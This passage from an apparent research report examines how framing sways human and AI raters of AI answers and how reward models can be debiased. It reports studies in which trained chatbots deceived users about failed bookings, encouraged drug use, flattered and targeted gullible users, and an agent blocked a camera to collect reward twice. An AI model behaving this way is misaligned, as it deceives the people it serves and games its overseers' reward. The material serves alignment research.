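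In a follow-up that also went partly wrong, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. They asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge each route by its points and by where it left the vehicle. The question did not shift preferences significantly in that direction, but it did shift them significantly towards regret. A developer therefore has to test a new question's effect before relying on it.

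### Correcting raters or steering them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change what people value, only how they express it. This is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same point values. If an algorithm assumes that raters are reporting partial return when they are reporting regret, it will learn the wrong values. A clearer question can prevent this mismatch, much as asking for a temperature in Celsius prevents an answer in Fahrenheit.

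But the researchers also suggest that even with a perfect model of how people form preferences, a designer might want to steer raters toward a different one because it makes learning easier. In one of their experiments, untrained people's preferences fitted regret better than trained people's preferences fitted partial return, so the training pushed people away from their usual way of judging.

The risk is greater for the lung operation because nobody has taught raters how many points a year of life is worth. "Which treatment is safer at the outset?" favours radiation, and "Which treatment gives a better chance of being alive after five years?" favours surgery. Both questions are clear, but choosing either one settles a trade-off that the patient has to make.

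Replacing a rating question can help raters report a judgement they already wanted to make, or it can substitute a judgement the designer finds convenient. To check which has happened, developers can explain the old and new questions to raters and ask which one they had meant to answer. If many choose the old question, the new data may be more consistent without being a better record of what people approve of.

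### Rubrics and more time

A rubric lists what raters should consider, and sometimes how much each item counts. It can keep an answer's confident tone from making a rater overlook the five-year figures.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested something close to a strict rubric by teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret and choose accordingly. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training significantly changed preferences in the intended direction. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the partial return training still worked. People trained in regret, which is harder to calculate, reported more trouble concentrating.

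In another experiment, the researchers displayed partial return or regret beside each route without telling people to use it. People's preferences still moved significantly towards the displayed number. A rubric probably has a similar effect, leading raters to give more weight to what it lists and less to what it leaves out. If a rubric had five lines about survival and one about kindness, raters would infer that kindness matters less, even if nobody intended that.

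Stating a criterion does not guarantee that a judge will apply it. Tripathi and colleagues told AI judges to consider only whether answers followed formatting instructions, but the judges still favoured assertive answers in direct comparisons.

Giving raters extra time is meant to reduce hasty judgements. At $15 an hour, the rate Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay, a five-second judgement costs about 2 cents and a two-minute one costs 50 cents. Extra time should help raters who know what to check, such as whether the adviser gave figures for both treatments, but it is less likely to help those who have misunderstood the numbers. A compulsory wait may also make raters suspect a hidden fault in the answer and mark down sound advice.

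### Considering the opposite

People tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not stop them from favouring studies that supported their side. They judged the studies more evenly when told to ask themselves whether they would have been as favourable, or as harsh, had the same study's results pointed the other way.

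A rater of the lung recommendation could ask herself, "Would I give this score if the same answer had described deaths instead of survivors?" She could also ask whether she would accept equally thin evidence for radiation. These questions give her something specific to check, whereas a warning about bias leaves her to guess what the bias is.

Hsee and colleagues describe a survey in which people recalled decisions that had turned out well or badly. The clearest difference between the two kinds of decision was whether people had considered alternatives. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, since knowing how a decision turned out can affect how people remember making it.

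The exercise takes time on every answer and suggests to the rater that her first score was wrong. She may change a sound judgement just to show an open mind, so it is worth recording her score before and after the question.

### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their scores can uncover mistakes that the scores alone don't show. In a third experiment, Macchi and Zulato used only mortality figures and asked people why they chose surgery or radiation. Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading the original wording, 53 gave its long-term results as the reason, although surgery's are better.

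However, an explanation does not prove what caused a choice. In a study of what they call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. In later experiments on moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and half of the changes.

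Wu repeated the experiment with 50 paid raters of AI answers. Each rater saw 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one each time. In four cases, the next page displayed the answer the rater had *rejected*, labelled it as the one she had selected, and asked for a justification. Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Their written reasons fell into four groups:

| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share |
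|---|---|---|
| Reported that this was not the selected answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a rater had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The answer swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The rater praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

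Raters did not report 91% of swaps, but they defended a choice they had not made less often than that. In over a third of cases, their reasons still matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. They clearly defended the swapped answer in 21% of cases. Wu used AI systems to classify the explanations and checked the classifications by hand. Raters saw only one answer on the second page, whereas many rating tools keep both on the screen.

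The experiment shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a choice was reason-responsive. A rater swayed by a confident tone could honestly write that she preferred the answer for its survival figures. Because the swaps happened after raters had chosen, the experiment doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary.

Wu suggests that raters state their criteria before choosing, which may work better than asking for reasons afterwards. Writing takes time in both cases, and it probably favours merits that are easy to put into words. A nurse who senses a dangerous drug combination but can't say why might abandon a good judgement.

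### AI critiques and debate

An AI critic can list an answer's faults for the rater. In a debate, one AI system argues for the answer and another argues against it. Both methods can reveal an omission that the rater would not have found alone, such as a missing five-year survival figure.

But AI critics can be swayed too. Wu had AI judges choose between two responses, then told them, "I think you should reconsider", claiming that the other response was much better. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Stronger models may do better. Still, a developer should hide the rater's score from the critic, which might otherwise just agree with it. The assertive answers that persuaded Tripathi and colleagues' judges might also persuade a critic.

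A critique's own wording and tone can also affect ratings. A long list of trivial faults can make a good answer look bad. A debate that gives both sides equal space can make a weak objection look as serious as a strong one, and the more skilful debater may be wrong. Raters should therefore score the answer both before and after they read any criticism. A developer can have more confidence in a change in score if the rater links it to a checkable fact.

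### A protocol for the lung operation

The following procedure combines these methods for an adviser that recommends surgery. The order matters because a rater can't give a first impression after reading a critique.

1. **Choose the question.** The developer states what the rating is for, such as "How good is this advice for a patient who has not yet decided how to weigh early risk against long-term survival?" She tests the question on a small group first.
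2. **Prepare the facts.** A doctor checks the figures for surgery and radiation. A table shows how many patients survive and how many die in each period, as separate numbers that readers can safely add. Half the raters see survivors first and half see deaths first.
3. **Prepare the answer.** An editor puts the advice into plain language but keeps any hedge that reflects real uncertainty. The doctor confirms that the meaning has not changed, and the editor does not fill in anything the adviser left out.
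4. **Collect a first score.** The rater names the facts that matter most to her, reads the answer and the table, and scores the advice from 0 to 100. She can choose "I can't judge this" without losing pay.
5. **Consider the opposite.** She asks herself whether she would give the same score if the evidence were the same but the advice favoured radiation. She may revise her score, and the software keeps both.
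6. **Compare.** She sees the advice beside a recommendation for radiation, in random order, and says which is better or that they are equally good.
7. **Read a critique.** An AI critic that has not seen her scores lists possible errors and omissions, with a source for each. She gives a final score and names any fact that changed her mind.
8. **Rate the original wording.** She reads the adviser's own text and separately scores its clarity and kindness.

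If the full procedure takes six minutes, each rating costs $1.50 at $15 an hour. A developer could use it on a sample of answers and a shorter version on the rest. She could also give some raters the adviser's original text instead of the edited version, and measure how much the procedure changes frame sensitivity and reason sensitivity.

The procedure leaves several problems uncorrected. If the doctor's figures are wrong, even careful raters will all give the wrong score. The table still makes survival more prominent than outcomes it omits, such as pain or time in hospital. Varying the order balances its influence across raters, but it still influences each of them, and they all see the same question, which is itself a frame. A rater who can't decide between an early risk and a later gain may still choose based on some detail of the display.

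## Training an approval model to ignore framing

Even under a careful protocol, framing still has some effect on the ratings, and a policy trained on them can learn to exploit it. Suppose answer A about the lung operation has a merit of 70 and its wording adds nothing, while answer B has a merit of 60 but its survival wording adds 17 points. Raters give A a 70 and B a 77, so the policy learns to write answers like B.

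If the policy could freely add the survival wording to A, A would score 87 and the patient would still get the better advice. But finding more appealing wording is usually easier than giving better advice. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. Merit and boost are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 points. On average, the winner will rate about 20 points above a typical answer, but only about 4 of those points will be merit. Choosing by merit alone would gain about 9 points of merit.

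### Policies that find the raters they can sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round they collected conversations, picked out the best and worst rated, and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. Other language models played the users in four settings:

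- A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence approves if the chatbot encourages him.
- A user wants to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool fails where he can't see it.
- A user is unsure about doing something harmful, such as skipping a transplant drug. If he does it, he enjoys it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- A user asks political questions that give away his own opinion.

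Within a few rounds, the chatbots encouraged drug use, reported failed bookings as successes, left out dangers and agreed with extreme political views. Only some of these are framing effects. A user who approves of being told he is a genius is responding to flattery, but one who approves of a false booking confirmation is responding sensibly to false evidence.

In the first setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users easy to sway and gave the chatbot notes on each user's history. It learned to behave badly with those users and normally with everyone else. When a man described as independent said he kept losing his temper, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes. It told an otherwise almost identical man, described as gullible, that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive. Averaging over many raters gives little protection if the policy can tell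 them apart. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the policy normally gets no information about who will judge it.

Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it made the chatbots look safer on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers' own instructions made the simulated users easy to sway, so the experiment shows what training can do with such raters but doesn't measure how common they are.

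Some evidence also comes from real people. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback could learn to convince raters that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings alone contributed.

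### Teaching with altered pairs

An approval model can't always learn to ignore a frame from ordinary ratings, however many there are. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a simple proof in *RRM*. Let $S$ be how much better one answer is than another, and $A$ how much longer it is. Suppose a rater prefers the first answer with probability $\sigma(\beta_S S+\beta_A A)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ as in the Bradley-Terry model. If better answers are always longer in the same proportion, so that $A=S$, the probability depends only on $\beta_S+\beta_A$. A model that scores answers only on quality then makes the same predictions as one that scores them only on length. Quality and length are less closely tied in real data, but developers still need examples in which they don't rise together.

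Liu and colleagues create training pairs by borrowing answers from other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers are labelled a tie. If the question is about surgery, a plain answer about surgery is preferred to a long, well-formatted one about baking. On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, though accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers 29% shorter, and they won more often against GPT-4's answers when the comparison adjusted for length.

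Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained this way cannot depend on features unrelated to the prompt. That seems too strong, because the new pairs mostly teach relevance. A model could score all off-topic answers alike and still score the survival wording higher when both answers are about the operation.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also edit the answers themselves. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

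1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, changing as little else as possible. For the lung operation, it might remove the five-year survival figures. The version with the figures gets the label "better".
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the pair gets the label "tie".
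4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original ratings.

If $\Delta$ is the gap between two scores, training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The first sum rewards the model for scoring the better answer higher. The second sum is smallest when tied answers get equal scores, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda=1$, a tied pair contributes 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.89 if they differ by 1.28, the size of the framing effect in the original lung cancer data.

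Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM. For models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly, accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Type of question | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

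With Bradley-Terry scoring, Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). RRM's effects also depend on the data. In this comparison, RRM lowered accuracy on safety and raised it on reasoning, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.

Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. But it was still far from ignoring wording, since its accuracy was about 20% lower on the altered material than on the original, compared with 22% for RRM.

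A developer could instead label the survival and mortality versions of one answer a tie. Srivastava and colleagues tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but warn that paraphrasing can also change an answer's quality. They also rewrote the worse answer in a pair to match the better one's content, but kept the worse answer's style. These ties did best on altered wording, while the unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. For framing in particular, direct ties seem worth the effort of checking them.

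Crome works without a list of frames, but it relies on a language model to list the merits. If that list omits kindness, for example, none of the edited pairs will train the approval model to reward it.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a variant that starts from biases already found in a reward model. A rewriter adds the suspect feature, such as flattery, to the rejected answer and leaves the preferred answer unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches the model not to favour a worse answer because it contains flattery. But if flattery then appears mostly in rejected answers, the model may learn to penalise praise even when it is deserved.

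### Penalising dependence on a feature

Developers can also change the training objective instead of the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, name an unwanted feature, such as length, and sort the answers into bins by it. To the usual loss they add

$$\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(p_m,p_{m'})$$

Here $p_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far two distributions differ. The penalty is zero when long and short answers have the same distribution of scores. A "conditional" version makes this comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

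To test the method on flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

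However, the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that it can distinguish flattery from accurate agreement.

The penalty can also remove useful information. Wang and colleagues used policies to classify film reviews as positive or negative, in a dataset where a topic such as acting was correlated with positive opinions. The conditional penalty reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the topic fell from 74% to 61%. The basic penalty left more bias than the conditional penalty but raised that accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy.

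Equal scores across bins make sense only if the feature is unrelated to merit in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score hardly changes with length on mathematics problems. That is reassuring if longer solutions are no more likely to be right, but the same result would be a fault on medical questions if longer answers are better because they include the five-year figures. The weight of the penalty also matters. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a weak penalty leaves the bias in place, while a very strong one removes it but greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

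A developer can detect overcorrection by testing a reward model on easy questions, where length and formatting go with correct answers, and on hard ones, where they don't. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), length and formatting help a reward model on the easy questions and hurt it on the hard ones. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses style-related features inside six reward models without retraining them, and raises accuracy on such hard questions by 7.3 points on average while preserving overall performance. Overall performance matters here because a model could score well on the hard set by preferring plain answers, and would then fail on the easy set.

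### Finding out what a model responds to

A developer needs to know that an influence exists before removing it. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers isn't enough to show that length affects the score, because long answers may differ in other ways. A developer can use a language model to change an answer's length, but the model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos.

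*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting twice. One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening to a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the rewriter changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect, which is zero.

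Simple comparisons greatly overstated the effect of length across several leading reward models. One model, designed partly to correct an earlier model's length bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions. If it added a warning whenever it described an operation in terms of deaths and removed the warning whenever it described survivors, the estimate would attribute the warning's effect to the mortality wording. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective. A developer also can't tell from their estimate whether to remove the influence it measures.

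### When the model ignores honest doubt

Developers could mistake hedging for framing and train the approval model to ignore it, because reward models have long penalised hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged statements an average of −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedges.

Suppose a developer labels "surgery is clearly better" and "surgery is probably better" as a tie wherever they occur. A hedge can carry information about the answer, but under these labels an adviser gains nothing by admitting doubt, even when the evidence is thin. The labels should depend on the facts, so that the confident version wins when the evidence is strong and the hedged version wins when it is weak. Someone therefore has to check the evidence for every pair.

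*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) sets a similar standard, ranking answers from best to worst as correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, and wrong and direct. Five reward models fell short of this standard. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

To reduce the bias, the researchers compared each model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, took the average difference as a direction representing hedging, and subtracted it. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could get right and hedged answers on the others.

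The researchers then attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and removed the directions associated with those labels. The table gives the correlation between the confidence label a model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. A strength of 1 removes the directions completely, and 1.5 overshoots.

| Reward model | Unchanged | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
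|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Fully removing the internal signal doubled the first model's correlation but eliminated most of it in the other two. The signal carried both a bias towards confident answers and information about when confidence was justified, in proportions that differed between models. A developer who measured only the bias would have missed the loss of correlation in those two models.

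Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in some newer reward models, which had been trained on data chosen to prevent a preference for long answers. These models penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers also failed to reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct users or causing other harm.

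### Exploits that replace the old ones

A list of frames may be out of date as soon as the policy starts training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The chatbot's score on MindEval, a separate test of counselling quality, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while its reward model score kept rising.

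The researchers collected the habits the policy had exploited, made about 15,000 new pairs in which the response without those habits was preferred, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy then exploited the retrained model, mostly in different ways.

Their alternative adds penalties while the policy is training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 responses and looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. Another model checks every response and subtracts half a point for each listed habit it finds. With these penalties, the chatbot peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and finished at 3.84. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the main test, which could have favoured the method, but a second judge, Kimi-K3, ranked the two chatbots the same way.

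This approach can catch a habit only after it has begun to spread, and it depends on a language model to judge which habits are bad. Still, the retraining result is a strong reason not to rely on a single clean-up of the ratings.

### Judging the plan by present approval

All these methods try to correct what the approval model has learned. A different approach changes when the overseer's approval counts. An agent that wants high future ratings could get them by changing the person who gives them. In 2018, Abram Demski compared this with an agent that rewrites its own utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, to give higher scores. The incentive disappears if the agent judges the rewrite by its current function. Christiano's approval-directed agent applies the same idea to a person by evaluating each plan with the overseer's present judgement.

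Suppose an adviser is choosing between two plans. It could give honest advice, which the overseer would rate 70 both now and later. Or it could flatter him for months until he rates everything 95, a plan he would rate 10 today if he understood it. The adviser will choose flattery if it maximises his future ratings, but honesty if it maximises his present approval.

Demski noted that nobody can personally review every plan an AI system considers, so a learned model has to stand in for the overseer, and that model may be wrong. Demski also noted that the overseer may lack the knowledge to judge an advanced plan.

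MONA turns part of this idea into a training method. The agent learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\text{Approval}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]$$

where $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action, $\gamma$ a discount on later steps and $h$ the number of steps that count. With $h=1$, an action earns only the overseer's approval of that action. The overseer may look far ahead when deciding whether to approve, but the agent gets no credit for making later approvals easier to win.

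In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the released results of one of the original experiments. In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera and then score twice for the same task. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning, but never with MONA and a perfect overseer, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with learned approval models. With the best of these, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to cheat, and the result doesn't show that MONA is safe with a learned approval model. Basing approval on the outcomes an agent has achieved adds a further risk, because it brings the method closer to ordinary reinforcement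 learning.

In one setting in Williams and colleagues' study, a chatbot that persuaded a user to skip his transplant drug gained partly from higher ratings later in the conversation. With present approval ($h=1$), those ratings would no longer reward the earlier advice. But in another setting, a user who wanted encouragement to take drugs approved as soon as he got it, so the same rule would still reward the chatbot for encouraging him.

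Framing effects are usually of this second kind. A rater shown answers A and B today gives them 70 and 77, even though no one has changed her beforehand. The agent's description of a plan is also a frame, and it can sway the overseer at the moment of judgement. Training on present approval removes the reward for making raters easier to sway in future, but the agent will still choose B.

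## Whether the line can be drawn without value judgements

An adviser explaining an operation has to choose its words, and so does an agent describing a plan to its overseer. Developers who want to train on approval of the advice rather than its wording need to know which word choices inform people and which merely sway them. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that nobody can draw this line in general without relying on values. If he is right, developers can't use a purely technical definition of manipulation to remove framing-driven approval from their ratings.

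### What an explainer and a manipulator have in common

Almost any AI system with a goal has some reason to influence people. It may need them to do something, or its goal may include their state of mind, since even a friendly system would want people to be happy. A ban on all influence would therefore rule out useful systems too, and a narrower ban has to separate manipulation from explanation. Armstrong's argument that this is hard runs roughly as follows:

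1. A good explainer selects, simplifies, orders and emphasises. A doctor describing lung surgery leaves out most of what she knows, including some details that are arguably relevant.
2. A skilled manipulator does the same things.
3. Truthfulness doesn't separate them. A speaker can manipulate someone with nothing but true statements, and even with the whole truth, by choosing the order.
4. The remaining difference is that the listener of a good explanation ends up understanding the situation better.
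5. Judging whether someone understands better takes values.

Rewarding an AI system for improving people's understanding also raises the original worry about manipulation, because it rewards the system for producing a particular state of mind.

One critic answered the fifth step by pointing out that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that as people learn more, they often come to care less about traditional practices and group identities. The critic's point holds for single facts, since a quiz can show whether a patient remembers that 34 of 100 surgery patients are alive after five years. But nobody can learn everything, and what matters to the patient determines whether she should have remembered that figure or the risk of dying in treatment.

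The fourth step is more doubtful. Explainers and manipulators may also differ in their aims, as many philosophers' definitions require, but knowing a speaker's aims does little to help sort ratings. Another critic observed that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail, so a better one may exist.

### Better beliefs and a worse choice

The same critic gave an example in which better understanding, in one natural sense, leaves a person worse off. Someone choosing between two options expects the first to be worth 1 and the second to be worth 2. Their true average values are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she picks the second.

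Now an adviser gives her plenty of accurate evidence about the second option and none about the first.

| | Expected payoff before | Expected payoff after | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second option | 2 | about 2/3 | 2/3 |

Her beliefs are now much closer to the truth, yet she switches to the first option and loses 1/6 on average. It doesn't take much evidence to do this. In the example her uncertainty about each option has a variance of 1. If each result she sees also has a variance of 1, and the results average 2/3, her estimate after $n$ of them is

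$$\frac{2+\tfrac{2}{3}n}{1+n}$$

This equals 1 when $n=3$, so a fourth result is enough to change her choice. If the adviser did this on purpose, the critic would call it manipulation.

An adviser could do the same to a lung cancer patient who is too hopeful about both surgery and radiation, by giving her the grim figures for surgery and saying nothing about radiation. She would then do better on a test of her overall accuracy.

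We could repair the definition by saying that people understand better when they choose better by their own standards. This works in the example because the payoffs are given, and it has the advantage of taking the person's values into account without adding the developer's. But the undecided lung cancer patient has no payoffs yet, and the conversation with the adviser may help to form them. Asking whether the information was useful is not enough either, because a true remark that only makes someone sadder is of no use to them, but few people would call it manipulation.

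### Free will and disapproval

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) suspects that the distinction has no precise definition that would help in building safe AI. He is looking for a motive that would stop a future AI with drives loosely modelled on human ones from manipulating people. He offers no opinion on language models.

In Byrnes's account, people intuitively treat a person's wants as uncaused. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act past her to Bob's free will and say he manipulated her. But wants do have causes. Hunger, for example, depends partly on a hormone released by an empty stomach. The better an observer can predict people from such causes, the less useful it is to think of their choices as starting with them. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people much as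 we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, as a system that responds to pushes.

This seems too quick. A person can be predictable because she responds to reasons. If we know that a patient would refuse surgery with a death rate of 40 in 100, we can predict her refusal even though nobody has manipulated her. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is designed to allow for choices that have causes. One commenter on Byrnes's essay describes deception without mentioning free will, as a case where A tells H something false, H acts on it, and the result suits A's preferences better than H's. That account works for lies, but it doesn't clearly cover the survival wording, which need not give anyone a false belief.

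Byrnes's second claim, which is more troubling for people who collect feedback, is that these words partly express approval or disapproval. We tend to call the same sort of influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. If he is right, asking raters to flag manipulative answers won't give developers an independent check on the raters' approval. For example, a rater who favours surgery may flag an answer that states its mortality rate but not one that states the equivalent survival rate.

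### Substitutes for a definition

Researchers have tried to restrict an AI system's influence without defining manipulation. In 2024, Max Harms suggested penalising the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that facts usually change plans rather than values. Learning that a shop is closed changes your plan to go there, while intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much you care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. But he still has no idea how to train such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

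Harms's distinction works well for the five-year survival figure, which can change a patient's choice of treatment without changing her values. It handles the undecided patient badly, because a good doctor might help her work out how much an extra year matters to her, and that would count as changing what she'd have valued if left alone.

Byrnes also considers comparing the person's conclusions with those she would reach after unlimited reflection. He thinks this is worth exploring, but doubts that such reflection has a definite result.

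A second substitute is indifference, meaning that the AI supplies information and has no preference about what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants AI systems to explain new and difficult ideas, and he doesn't believe they could do so without caring whether the listener understood. They would have to notice confusion and try to correct it. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries to change what a person believes will also influence what they want.

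A commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI tries to make people understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to affect their verdict. For a medical adviser, this seems the most promising of the substitutes. A nurse could check that the patient can explain the figures for both treatments, and the adviser would get no extra reward if the patient chose surgery. But someone would still have to decide which arguments the patient needs to understand.

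Another commenter proposes testing whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants everyone to choose surgery will adapt his arguments until everyone does, so we can predict the result without knowing anything about the patient. Patients who dread an early death and patients who want to see a child grow up might choose differently after honest advice. Developers could test an adviser this way by varying the patients' priorities. The test gives the wrong answer when the evidence supports the same choice for everybody, since a good adviser should persuade every patient to refuse a lethal dose. The commenter accepts that honest advice will sometimes lead different people to the same choice.

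The third substitute is low impact. Changing someone's goals tends to have large effects, so an AI that kept its effects small might leave people's goals alone. Byrnes answers that good advice has large effects too. A patient who learns the five-year figures may choose a different treatment and live years longer as a result.

Armstrong had a more general doubt about low impact. Whatever an AI does, we can invent a goal for which that action is the worst possible, so a measure of impact has to leave some goals out. One critic thought a broad set of simple goals would be enough. In Armstrong's experience, specifying which goals are reasonable again requires value judgements.

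### Clear cases on either side

A vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Armstrong himself says that extreme manipulation differs from explanation even if no sharp line divides them. Developers can therefore ban clear cases of manipulation, such as an adviser inventing a survival rate or threatening a patient.

Much of the testing described earlier also still works if he is right. A developer can measure frame sensitivity without taking a view on surgery. She made her value judgement earlier, when she listed deaths as a reason and the choice between two equivalent wordings as a frame. She can state that judgement openly, and people who disagree can change the list and repeat the test.

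A vague boundary causes more trouble once a policy is being trained against it. If doubtful cases turn up by chance, a few wrong labels make little difference. But a policy trained to maximise reward will move towards whatever the ban leaves out, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did when it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Armstrong expects bans to work best on systems of limited capability.

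His other suggestion is to give the AI values close to ours, so that it has less reason to manipulate us and any manipulation is less severe. This may be enough in practice, but it can't be the first step for developers who are using ratings to teach the AI those values. Byrnes adds that values can change. An AI that wants some outcome and also wants to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms towards that outcome and think of this as helpful advice.

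Consent settles some cases. People agree to therapy or coaching knowing that it may change them. But some clients later feel that the therapist manipulated them. Satisfaction afterwards doesn't prove that there was no manipulation, since a brainwashed person may be delighted with the result. For this reason, Byrnes thinks people should judge an influence before it happens.

One commenter proposes that the AI report anything its user might regard as manipulative and let the user decide. Another replies that a capable AI could steer the user away from asking awkward questions. Judging plans by the overseer's present approval has the same weakness, because it depends on the same kind of human decision.

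### Measuring tactics and effects separately

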